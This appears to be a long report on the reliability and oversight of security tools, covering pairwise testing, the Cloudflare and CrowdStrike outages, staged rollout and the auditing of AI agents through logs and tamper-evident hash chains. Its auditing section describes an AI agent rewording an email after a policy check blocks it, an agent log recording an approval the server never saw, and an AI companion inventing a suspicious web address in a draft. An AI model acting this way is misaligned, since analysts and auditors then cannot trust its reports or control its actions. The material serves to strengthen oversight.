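Perrow's interactive complexity is hard to measure. Complexity can be defined more narrowly as the number of untested interactions between a system's parts, which engineers can count. By this definition, a kill switch adds complexity to a tool until somebody tests it, because it may behave differently with each rule, feature and software version it acts on.

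### Counting the combinations

A security tool with 20 independent on/off switches has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combined settings. At one minute per test, trying them all would take about two years. Many real settings have more than two values, which makes the number of combinations far larger. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe an industrial control system with 20 sensors that can each report ten values. Testing every combination would take billions of years.

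Pairwise testing is a common shortcut in which engineers test every combination of settings for any two switches at least once. Twenty on/off switches form 190 pairs with four combinations each, or 760 in total. A single test covers 190 of these, so engineers need few tests.

Eight tests are enough to try every pair of the 20 switches in all four on/off combinations. In the first test, every switch is off. Each switch is then on in exactly four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each switch. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so there are enough sets for all 20 switches. Any two of these sets overlap, so any two switches are on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each switch is also on at least once while the other is off.

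Pairwise testing can miss faults that need three or more particular settings together. With three switches, four tests cover every pair of settings: one with all three off, and three that each have a different two on. None of these tests has all three on, so they miss a fault that appears only then. For 20 switches, testers would have to cover 9,120 three-way combinations of settings, compared with 760 pairs.

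Studies cited in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial software testing* estimate that pairwise testing can find anywhere from 50% to 97% of faults. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a typical example of such a fault, in a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found faults that took a combination of as many as six settings to trigger, but none that needed seven. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the overwhelming majority need three or fewer.

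Kuhn cautions that the evidence for the upper limit comes from six studies and is not conclusive. A fault that needs seven particular settings would also occur very rarely, so its absence from failure records is weak evidence that no such fault exists. But if the pattern holds, most of the million combinations are harmless, and engineers can find most faults by testing small groups of settings, as long as the right settings are on their list.

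### The kill switch that took down websites

In the first week of December 2025, a critical flaw became public in React, software that many developers use to build websites. Cloudflare wanted its web application firewall to catch attacks on the flaw. The firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request's body in memory for inspection. Next.js, a popular framework based on React, accepts up to 1 megabyte by default, so engineers began raising the firewall's limit to match.

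While gradually releasing this change, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off on 5 December.

They did this with a kill switch designed to disable a malfunctioning rule quickly. The switch had helped in several earlier incidents, and staff followed the standard procedure. But the command went through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. The company was already reviewing that system because of the November outage.

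Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip". The action "execute" runs another set of rules. The testing tool relied on an "execute" rule that ran the test rules, and nobody had ever applied the kill switch to a rule of that kind. In simplified form, the software worked like this:

```
for each rule:
    if the kill switch is on for this rule:
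        skip the rule
    else if the rule's action is "execute":
        run the other set of rules
        create a record of where the results are

for each rule:
    if the rule's action is "execute":
        open its record and collect the results
```

The first half correctly skipped the rule, so the test rules did not run and the software created no record. The second half checked only that the rule's action was "execute", then tried to open the missing record. This caused an error, and the server returned an error page instead of the customer's website. The flaw had been in the code for years. Also checking in the second half that the record existed would have prevented the outage.

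The kill switch change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48, stopping the testing tool completely. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, which turned the tool back on, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. For about 25 minutes, nearly every request failed at websites that used both the older version of Cloudflare's relay software and its standard set of managed firewall rules. Those websites accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic (ordinary web requests) that Cloudflare served.

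The newer relay software did not have this error. Cloudflare credits Rust, the programming language used for the newer version, which prevents this type of mistake. Rust is not a complete defence, since it was the newer software that crashed in November. Running two versions limited the damage in December, but it also gave engineers twice as many combinations to test.

Pairwise testing could easily have missed the fault. The four hypothetical tests below cover every pair of conditions, and all of them would pass.

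| Test | Kill switch | Rule's action | Relay software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Block | Newer | Works |
| 2 | Off | Execute | Older | Works |
| 3 | On | Block | Older | Works |
| 4 | On | Execute | Newer | Works |
| Not run | On | Execute | Older | Websites fail |

A full test of the kill switch would still have taken little work. Cloudflare names four actions, and the software had two versions, so engineers would have had only eight cases to test with the switch on. Engineers can often test an off switch on each kind of thing it can turn off, even though they cannot test everything a large system might do.

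Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, strongly supports kill switches but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity and can fail in new ways. The outage supports this warning. It is also direct evidence that complexity makes the effects of a stop hard to predict, since experienced staff followed a proven procedure and had no reason to expect trouble. But it is a poor argument for having fewer kill switches, because without one the engineers would have no quick way to disable a rule that was blocking customers.

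### CrowdStrike's missing value

The worldwide crash of 19 July 2024 also began with a case that nobody had tested. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) explains that the company sent its endpoint agent two kinds of content. The first came with each new version of the agent, which CrowdStrike tested on its own machines and then with early adopters before general release. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second, "Rapid Response Content", describes newly observed attack behaviour. It came directly from the cloud without staged release or an option to delay it, so a company that kept its agents a version behind could still receive new content immediately.

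The failure developed over five months:

1. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the agent introduced a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which are channels that programs use to exchange data. The definition listed 21 fields for detection rules to match, but the agent's code supplied only 20 values.
2. In tests, the 21st field always held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the agent never looked up the missing value. The same was true of four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April, and they worked normally.
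3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules. One of them required a specific match in the 21st field. The program that checks new content assumed that the agent would supply 21 values, and approved the rule.
4. On customers' machines, the agent looked for the 21st value in a list of 20 and read whatever lay beyond the end of the list. This was not a valid memory address. Because the agent's driver ran in the kernel, the error crashed Windows.

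CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a combination of errors, including the mismatch, the missing check on the length of the list, and the lack of a test without a wildcard. Revealing the fault required only a specific value in the 21st field, not an unusual combination of settings, but all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there. Twenty-one tests, each putting a specific value in a different field, would have exposed the problem. CrowdStrike now runs tests of this kind.

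Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and other critical services. Geller (2026) reports losses of more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. That protected machines that had not yet received the file, but the others already had a copy on disk. When one of those machines restarted, the agent's driver loaded early, as it must to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. It then read the stored file and crashed Windows again. The machine had to stay on long enough to download the corrected file.

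Some machines could do this, so CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), the alert it sent customers that day, advised restarting first. If the machine crashed again, somebody had to start it in safe mode or the Windows recovery environment, find the faulty file, delete it and restart. Machines with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key. If a company stored those keys on a server that had also crashed, it would have had to repair that server first.

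Microsoft produced a tool that found and deleted the file automatically, but the steps in CrowdStrike's *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024) still required someone to insert a USB drive in each machine, choose it from the startup menu and enter the recovery key if prompted. Administrators couldn't plug a USB drive into a rented cloud server, so they had to attach its disk to a working server, delete the file and return the disk, or restore a copy of the disk made before 04:09. By 29 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows agents online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

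CrowdStrike says this content was separate from the agent's AI, which comes with new versions of the agent. The company has a commercial interest in that distinction, but its published crash data support the claim, because they show an ordinary program reading past the end of a list. But AI components can fail in much the same way. The file behind Cloudflare's November outage fed a machine-learning model and contained more entries than the software could handle.

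### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

Both companies had released program code in stages but sent some configuration everywhere at once. They have since extended staged rollout to configuration. CrowdStrike first tries new content on a small group of machines, then releases it to successively larger groups, or "rings". At each ring it waits and collects data before continuing. If machines crash or slow down, or false alarms suddenly increase, it can withdraw the content.

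Cloudflare built Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses the change if there is a problem. It works for data files such as the one that failed in November and for controls such as the December kill switch. Cloudflare says most internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If Cloudflare had used its kill switch on a representative 1% of its servers, about 0.28% of traffic would have failed instead of 28%. These estimates assume that staff or software would have noticed the problem and stopped the rollout at 1%, which seems likely because both faults were severe and appeared quickly.

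Detecting less obvious faults requires a larger first group. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of machines at random, the chance that at least one of *n* test machines shows it is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one machine in 1,000, a group of 1,000 has only a 63% chance of revealing it, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. A group made up entirely of office laptops, however large, will miss a fault that occurs only on payment servers.

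Automatic rollback can save the time people spend confirming a problem. In December, 21 minutes passed between Cloudflare's first alerts and the reversal, although the reversal itself took about a minute. But the software needs a reliable sign of trouble. Error pages are easy to count, whereas a firewall records wrongly blocked requests as prevented attacks, so an online shop could watch for a drop in completed orders instead.

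A rollback sent from the cloud would not have helped the CrowdStrike machines that kept crashing, because they could not receive the command. They would have needed a local rollback. For example, each machine could keep its previous content and return to it after two failed starts. This would add another path to test, including the case where an intruder deliberately crashes the machine to make it use old content.

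CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over where and when new content is installed. A hospital could try it on training-room computers before it reaches the wards, though somebody would need the authority to delay an update and the time to check the results. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that Microsoft also requires vendors in its antivirus programme to release updates gradually and monitor them.

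An administrator also needs to know which machines have received an update. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a dashboard for its Defender products listing devices that are out of date or have trouble communicating with the cloud service. The dashboard was due to reach public preview within weeks of the 17 November 2026 announcement. In an outage like CrowdStrike's, the list could help staff find the machines that still need repair.

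Better code can keep a bad file or command from causing an outage. Cloudflare traces both of its outages to code that assumed its input would always be valid. The company has since adopted coding rules, and AI reviewers check all its code against them and send possible violations to a person. Cloudflare believes these rules would have prevented both faults. That is plausible, but it wrote the rules with those faults in mind, and the next failure may involve an assumption the rules don't cover.

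### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft's longer-term remedy is to let security products do more of their work in user mode, where ordinary programs run. If CrowdStrike's content update had crashed only a user-mode program, the machines could probably have stayed on, with less protection for a while, and downloaded the corrected file.

Microsoft announced in *What's next* (2026) that the new Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. The platform lets security products monitor files, programs, the registry (where Windows stores settings) and other system objects, and block suspicious activity, without running their own code in the kernel. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms to restore the system.

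Eight vendors, including Microsoft itself, have announced dates for products that use the platform:

| Product | Planned availability |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender Antivirus Free | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft Defender | First quarter of 2027, in preview |
| ESET Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne Singularity | First half of 2027 |
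| Trellix EDRF | First half of 2027 |
| TrendAI Vision One | First half of 2027 |

*Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the change as a partial transition that will make these products rely far less on kernel drivers. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection, which suggests that its driver will remain. A faulty update could therefore still crash Windows if it affects code that stays in the kernel.

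Vendors have reasons to keep some kernel code. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows architecture, told Geller in March 2026 that a kernel driver can stop a new program before it does anything. A user-mode product would detect the program only after it had started, which could be too late if the program did its damage quickly. Microsoft says products on the new platform can block events as well as observe them, which would solve this problem if the block takes effect before the program runs.

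Moving a security tool out of the kernel may also make it easier to stop, both for its owner and for an attacker. Intruders use programs designed to disable endpoint agents. Jeff Tang, an independent security consultant, argued that a user-mode product has the same powers as the malware it is trying to stop, so either could shut down the other. This somewhat overstates the problem, because a user-mode product can still run as one of Windows's protected services.

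Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expected some functions to run in the kernel and others outside it. The vendors' plans so far fit that prediction. How much the change reduces the risk of another mass crash will depend on which functions move out of the kernel, especially whether the code that reads frequent content updates is among them.

### Does staged rollout leave machines exposed?

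Attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, so it may seem reckless to make most machines wait for protection. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the update. Let *q* be the chance that an update is faulty, *F* the cost if the faulty version reaches every machine, *e* the hourly cost of exposure across all machines, and *D* the delay in hours. Assume that the first group always reveals a fault. Staged rollout then spares the remaining machines from the fault but makes those same machines wait, so the size of the first group cancels out. The delay is worthwhile, on average, when

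*qF* > *eD*.

Suppose one update in 10,000 is faulty and would cost a company £20 million, so *qF* is £2,000. The table shows how long the company could reasonably wait for three kinds of update.

| Update (invented figures) | Hourly cost of exposure | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that collects data on possible new attacks | £50 | 40 hours |
| Rule against malware that is spreading elsewhere | £1,000 | 2 hours |
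| Fix for a flaw that attackers are using against similar companies | £20,000 | 6 minutes |

Six minutes can be enough to catch a severe fault. Alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the December change. CrowdStrike's agent failed the next time Windows notified it of named-pipe activity, which is routine on a Windows machine.

Neither change was urgent enough to justify skipping a staged rollout. CrowdStrike's July content was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Cloudflare was gradually releasing an urgent change, a larger memory limit to help protect customers from the React flaw, but the change it sent everywhere within seconds only turned off an internal tool.

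The objection is stronger when attackers are already exploiting a flaw or can learn how to from the update. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites a warning from Google that attackers use language models and AI agents to analyse security patches and find the flaws they fix. Once a patch reaches its first users, attackers can study it and attack users still waiting for it. Long delays were dangerous even before attackers had such help. In 2003, the US Navy spent a month on testing, which let Welchia in.

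The order of the stages also matters. When Cloudflare updates the system that runs customers' own programs, it starts with free customers and moves more slowly with its most critical services. This order makes sense if the main danger is a faulty update. But if a vendor released urgent firewall rules in the same order, the services with the most to lose would wait longest for protection. In an emergency, it would be better to test the rules briefly on a varied sample and then update the most exposed machines.

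Hurried patching can itself cause outages. In November 2026, a series of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, among others. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe organisations racing to patch flaws found by AI tools, and report that work on flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had caused some limited outages and delays.

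They list large failures but quote an official linking only one, the NSA's, to patching. An internal network that the agency uses for classified information went offline on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network was offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, but neither establishes that haste was to blame, since a patch installed slowly can also keep a system from restarting.

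The other explanations differed. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, Apple cited an internal update, and the FAA had a network malfunction. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun deploying in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. It did not say what the fix was for. The Trump administration said there was no indication that the latest outages were linked.

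Failures can cluster in one month by chance alone. Surfing Complexity illustrates this with 12 plane crashes scattered at random over a year. The probability of exactly one crash in each month is about 1 in 19,000, so some month will almost certainly have more than one. The November outages therefore don't show by themselves that patching has become more dangerous. Showing that would require comparing the share of installed patches that failed before and after AI tools began finding so many flaws.

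Microsoft's defect also shows a limit of staged rollout. A fault that stays hidden for months will pass every stage that lasts hours or days, and the change may be everywhere by the time the fault appears. Engineers then need a rollback that still works after months of other changes. Newer parts of the system may not work with the old version, so engineers would have to keep that version and also test it with those parts.

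## Auditing: reconstructing what a tool did and why

Engineers can reverse a faulty change only if they can identify it. A modern security tool may combine detection rules, a model, a policy and several playbooks, so engineers have to trace the damage back to its cause using whatever records the tool kept.

### Logs, explanations and audits

People often use "audit trail" for three different things. A *log* lists what a tool did, such as disabling an account at a certain time. An *explanation* gives the reasons for a decision, for example that the account had logged in from two continents within twenty minutes. An *audit* compares the action with the rules in force at the time to check whether the tool had the authority to act.

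A firewall may log every request it blocks without recording why. A language model can write a fluent explanation for an action nobody authorised. An authorised action can still be a mistake if the policy let the model act whenever it was confident and the model was confident but wrong.

Staff need the log and the explanation to stop the right component. The log shows which component acted, so staff don't disable the endpoint agents when the orchestration software sent the command. The explanation narrows the fault to one rule, model or setting, which staff can switch off while the rest keeps running. For the online shop in the earlier example, disabling one faulty rule cost £2,000, compared with £20,000 for stopping the whole firewall. The audit can usually wait until the harm has stopped, when the organisation decides whether the tool should keep its authority.

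Many logs record too little to reconstruct what a tool did and why. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records an AI agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. In another of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. A log of only the final email would leave out the first attempt. Shahriar and colleagues note that dividing work among several agents makes it harder to trace behaviour to any one of them.

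### An account disabled at 03:12

Suppose at 03:12 a company's login service disables the account of an engineer on night duty. The company's security operations centre runs an AI agent that reads alerts, uses a language model to assess whether each one is an attack, and can start playbooks. To find out what happened, staff need six records.

| Record | What it establishes | What staff lose without it |
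|---|---|---|
| Login service's entry | Which credential disabled the account, and when | Any way to tell a tool's action from an administrator's or an intruder's |
| Playbook run and version | Which steps ran, and in what order | The chance to repair the right version, if someone has edited the playbook since |
| Policy version | Whether the agent could act without approval at 03:12 | Any verdict on whether it had the authority |
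| Model version and output | What the model concluded, and how confidently | A fair retest, if the vendor has replaced the model since |
| Prompt | The instructions and data the model received | Any way to tell bad judgement from bad information, or to find text that an attacker planted |
| Alert and the events behind it | What started the investigation | Any way to check whether there was an attack |

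In this invented case, the alert was for impossible travel. The engineer had connected through a new company gateway abroad, which was missing from the month-old list of gateways in the prompt. The model estimated a 93% chance that the account had been stolen. The policy let the agent act alone above 90%, so it started the playbook that disabled the account. Staff can fix this by updating the list and restoring the account, without switching anything off. Without a record of the prompt, they would have seen only the model's wrong answer and might have withdrawn a model that was working well.

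The records also need a shared identifier. If the agent handled 40 alerts in the same minute, an auditor can't tell from timestamps alone which alert led to which playbook run.

Commercial tools keep some of these records. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that Defender tags the incident, labels the suspended user and lists the action in an "Action center", where an administrator can re-enable the account. Staff can therefore find the action and reverse it, but the description does not mention the model, prompt or policy version, which they would need to know to prevent a repeat.

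One missing record can make an audit impossible, even if the others survive. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's AI agent sends emails. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent, through a separate authorisation server that records the recipient and the attachment. For one such email, the firm lost the relevant hour of the server's log while moving its storage. The paper calls it "undecidable" whether the email broke the policy, because an approval may have been recorded in the lost hour. Reporting a violation would be an error, although the lost log is a failing in itself.

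For another email, the agent's own log showed that somebody had clicked to confirm it in the chat window, but the server's complete log contained no approval. Zhao and colleagues count this as a violation. The click shows only that something happened in the agent's interface under a user's account. By the same reasoning, if the agent in the 03:12 case had logged "analyst approved", an auditor would still want a record from a system the agent doesn't control, dated before 03:12 and naming the account and the action.

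Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, but it does not settle these details. Zhao and colleagues report that the requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for one group of uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. They also point out that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Many security tools may fall outside the high-risk category.

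### Tamper-evident logs

An intruder or an embarrassed administrator may want to change the records afterwards. Tamper-evident logging makes alterations detectable. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, which almost certainly changes if anything in the data does. Each record carries the hash of the one before it, so the records form a chain. In a simplified version of the formula that Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives, the hash of record *i* is

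*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, *e*ᵢ is the content of the record, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data together.

Suppose the model in the 03:12 case was only 71% confident, and someone changes the figure to 93% so that the action appears to meet the policy. The altered record no longer matches its hash. If they also replace the hash, the next record no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

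Someone with full control of the log can alter a record and recalculate every later hash so that the chain looks sound again. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for AI agents, acknowledges that only an outside reference reveals such a rewrite. It proposes regularly copying the latest hash to storage where nobody can alter it. If a company does this every hour, someone still has up to an hour to rewrite the newest records unnoticed. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest. In their design, auditors challenge the keeper to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the log is consistent with its earlier contents.

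A chain can also lose its newest records without any sign, because the remaining links are intact. This can happen without an attacker. Shaw tested a system that decides whether AI agents may take actions and logs each decision. In one set-up, the database confirmed each record before it was safely on disk. Shaw crashed it in five runs, which lost the records of seven decisions that the agents had already received, and every chain still passed its check.

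Finding missing records requires a second log that somebody else keeps. In the invented email case, the agent's signed and chained log lists three emails, while the mail gateway's log lists four. Zhao and colleagues also report an experiment in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications to test the software that runs an AI agent. A hash chain over that software's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. For disabled accounts, the login service's log can be the second record, since every such action has to pass through that service. Staff should check each log for entries missing from the other, because an entry that appears only in the agent's log may record an action that never took place. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions were logged but reached the agent's software after it had stopped waiting for them.

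*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that hashes can show that a record existed and has not changed, but not who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action or whether the record is correct. If the log contains the model's explanation that it disabled the account "because of a login from abroad", an intact hash chain shows that nobody has edited that explanation, but the foreign login may have made no difference to the model's decision.

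Staff can test a recorded reason, such as a foreign login, by running the same model version on the same prompt with that detail removed. They should do this several times, because a model's answers can vary. If the model usually still recommends disabling the account, the recorded reason was not necessary for the decision, though it may have contributed. This test is possible only if the company has kept the prompt and can still run that version of the model.

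Reliable logging also slows decisions down. Shaw's main design blocks every action until its record is safely stored. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks, every decision that reached an agent had a matching record. Storing the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision, and one customer could make about 58 decisions a second on the laptop Shaw used. That is fast enough for disabling accounts but much too slow for a busy web application firewall.

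This design also lets attackers stop a security tool by disabling its log, because the tool cannot act without one. Shaw's system has an alternative setting that lets the action proceed when the log fails and stores a note on the local machine that a decision record is missing. That setting seems better for a command to stop a tool, since a log failure shouldn't keep a faulty tool running.

### How well analysts check a tool's findings

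A person's stated reason may be no more reliable than a model's. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases based on real alarms from their own systems. The analysts had 30 minutes, without AI, to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why.

Security analysts in one study judged alarms correctly in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. Four of the six alarms were false, so an analyst who dismissed all of them would have scored 67%. Only 22 of the correct decisions came with a correct explanation. When a developer's normal work triggered an alarm, 11 analysts judged it correctly but only one could explain why it went off. Neither confidence nor experience predicted good explanations. Many analysts complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the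 asset database. The study covers one security operations center, and the time limit may have shortened the answers, but it suggests that an analyst's written justification is weak evidence of why an alarm went off.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* provides the fullest record of analysts using AI on live work, in a university SOC. It compares the AI companion's drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. The analysts reused some or all of the AI's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. They seem to have treated collecting evidence and judging it as separate jobs, and delegated mainly the collecting.

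Analysts sometimes disagreed with the companion because they had local knowledge. The companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of network tunnel that generally looks suspicious but is common among students who run their own devices. In another ticket, the companion included a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It looked like every other finding in the draft, and the analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where the address came from.

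Analysts barely used the companion until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. It handled 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four. The language model produced only text, so it could not have made up a screenshot. Other improvements came during the same months, and nobody independently checked whether the final verdicts were right. The figures therefore show that analysts wanted evidence they could check, but not that it made them more accurate.

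On 26 tickets in the study, analysts deleted the AI's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have been right to, but an auditor who reads only the filed report would think the case was clearer than the AI's draft indicated. An organisation therefore needs to keep the original draft as well.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

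| Explanation | Correct decisions | Trust score (0–100) | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar only | 65% | 54.2 | 18.4 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 62.7 | 16.7 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 71.4 | 21.2 |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 77.9 | 19.1 |

The type of explanation clearly affected decisions as well as trust. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Participants found the third type the most tiring, but it made them inspect the alert more closely. The study is small, and its author works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. It also had no group that worked without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations are better than none.

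Rajhans also gives no separate results for alerts on which the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy can hide how analysts handle those alerts. In an invented example, an AI is right about 90 alerts in 100. Without explanations, analysts accept 72 of its 90 correct findings and reject 8 of its 10 wrong ones, so 80 of their decisions are correct. With persuasive explanations, they accept 86 of the correct findings but reject only 4 of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 90%, but they become a worse safeguard against the AI's mistakes because they now accept six wrong findings instead of two.

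Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if correcting took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) looked only at cases where the AI's advice was wrong. The estimated chance of following it was 18.2% for members of the public and 8.3% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

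Professionals may resist automation bias better than such experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to be careful. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. SOC analysts are experts too, but they may still rely too much on a tool because they are busy and checking takes effort.

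Other research in SOCs mostly measures attitudes. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?*. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is worrying because a wrong finding can also come with a relevant explanation. By contrast, most practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks, and over-reliance was a central concern. Explanations also take time to read. In 32 interviews reported in the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, security professionals described fewer alerts but more work interpreting confidence scores and evidence.

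Some explanations probably help analysts decide, especially those that let them test the AI's reasoning, but there is stronger evidence that explanations raise trust than that they help people catch errors. Checking the AI's verdicts against the logs looks more promising. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one step challenges the AI's proposed verdict and another weighs both sides against the logs, asking for more evidence if some is missing. On 1,247 alerts from a staged four-day attack, the share of real attacks that the AI dismissed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%, and the system passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts. This improvement didn't depend on anyone finding an explanation convincing. However, a staged attack may be easier to judge than a live one.

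### Secrecy and hidden exclusion lists

Auditors need to see a tool's settings, but attackers can use them too. A list of antivirus exclusions may help an auditor find a dangerous gap, but it also shows an intruder where to hide malware.

Microsoft (2026) announced that from March 2026 Defender Antivirus would stop storing readable exclusions in the local Windows registry on devices that use Defender for Endpoint's own configuration management. Administrators of those devices must use supported commands such as Get-MpPreference to view the exclusions. The change does not affect other devices. Microsoft gave no reason for it, but probably wanted to make the list harder for intruders and their malware to find.

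Microsoft warned that monitoring scripts that read the registry directly would no longer work on the affected devices. A badly written script might find no entries and wrongly report that a machine has no exclusions. Investigators who work from a copy of a disk after an attack may also be unable to read the list of exclusions, because they cannot run the command on a machine that is switched off. Auditors who used to read the setting independently now have to rely on Defender to report it correctly.

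The security benefit depends on how much harder the command is to use than the registry. An intruder with administrator rights can presumably run the command too, though this may leave a trace. The change is reasonable if monitoring teams update their scripts and test them on a machine with a known exclusion.

AI tools create the same conflict. The researchers who built the university's AI companion did not publish its code or prompts, to avoid revealing which attacks the SOC looks for and where its coverage ends, so outsiders cannot check the system.

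Hashes offer a partial solution. An organisation can lodge a hash of its exclusion list with an outside party every day, keep the list secret, and show it to an auditor later. The auditor can then confirm that nobody has changed the list since the hash was lodged. The organisation should add a long random value before calculating the hash, or an attacker could guess likely lists and test them against the hash. *aiAuthZ* similarly includes hashes of personal data in its chain instead of the data itself, so the operator can erase old details without breaking the chain.

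### Vendors' accounts of their own failures

When a vendor's tool fails, customers usually depend on the vendor to explain why. The Stack, a technology news site, reported criticism that CrowdStrike's analysis of its July 2024 crash was long-winded and left out organisational causes. CrowdStrike explained that its tests never covered the faulty case, but not why experienced engineers had considered those tests sufficient. Lorin Hochstein, the software engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, argued that understanding an incident means reconstructing what people knew and what constraints they faced when they made their decisions.

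Much of the criticism that The Stack collected was brief social media comment. The technical account was unusually detailed, and outsiders could use it to identify the missing value and the missing check, which is more than many vendors disclose. But information about deadlines, staffing and earlier warnings would help customers judge whether a different error could get through in the same way.

In the same analysis, CrowdStrike announced that it had hired two outside software security companies to review the agent's code and was also conducting an independent review of its quality process from development to release. The code review could find other flaws but would not explain the decisions behind the tests. The process review might explain them if the reviewers could interview staff and read internal messages. A customer deciding whether to renew a contract could ask for the reviewers'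 names, the questions they had to answer and their findings.

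## Speed and autonomy: acting before a person can intervene

If a tool disables an engineer's account at 03:12, an audit can show why the next morning, but by then the tool may have disabled several hundred others. The harm a tool does before a person steps in depends on three properties that people often confuse. *Speed* is the number of actions it completes in a given time, *autonomy* is how far it acts without approval, and *authority* is what its permissions allow it to change.

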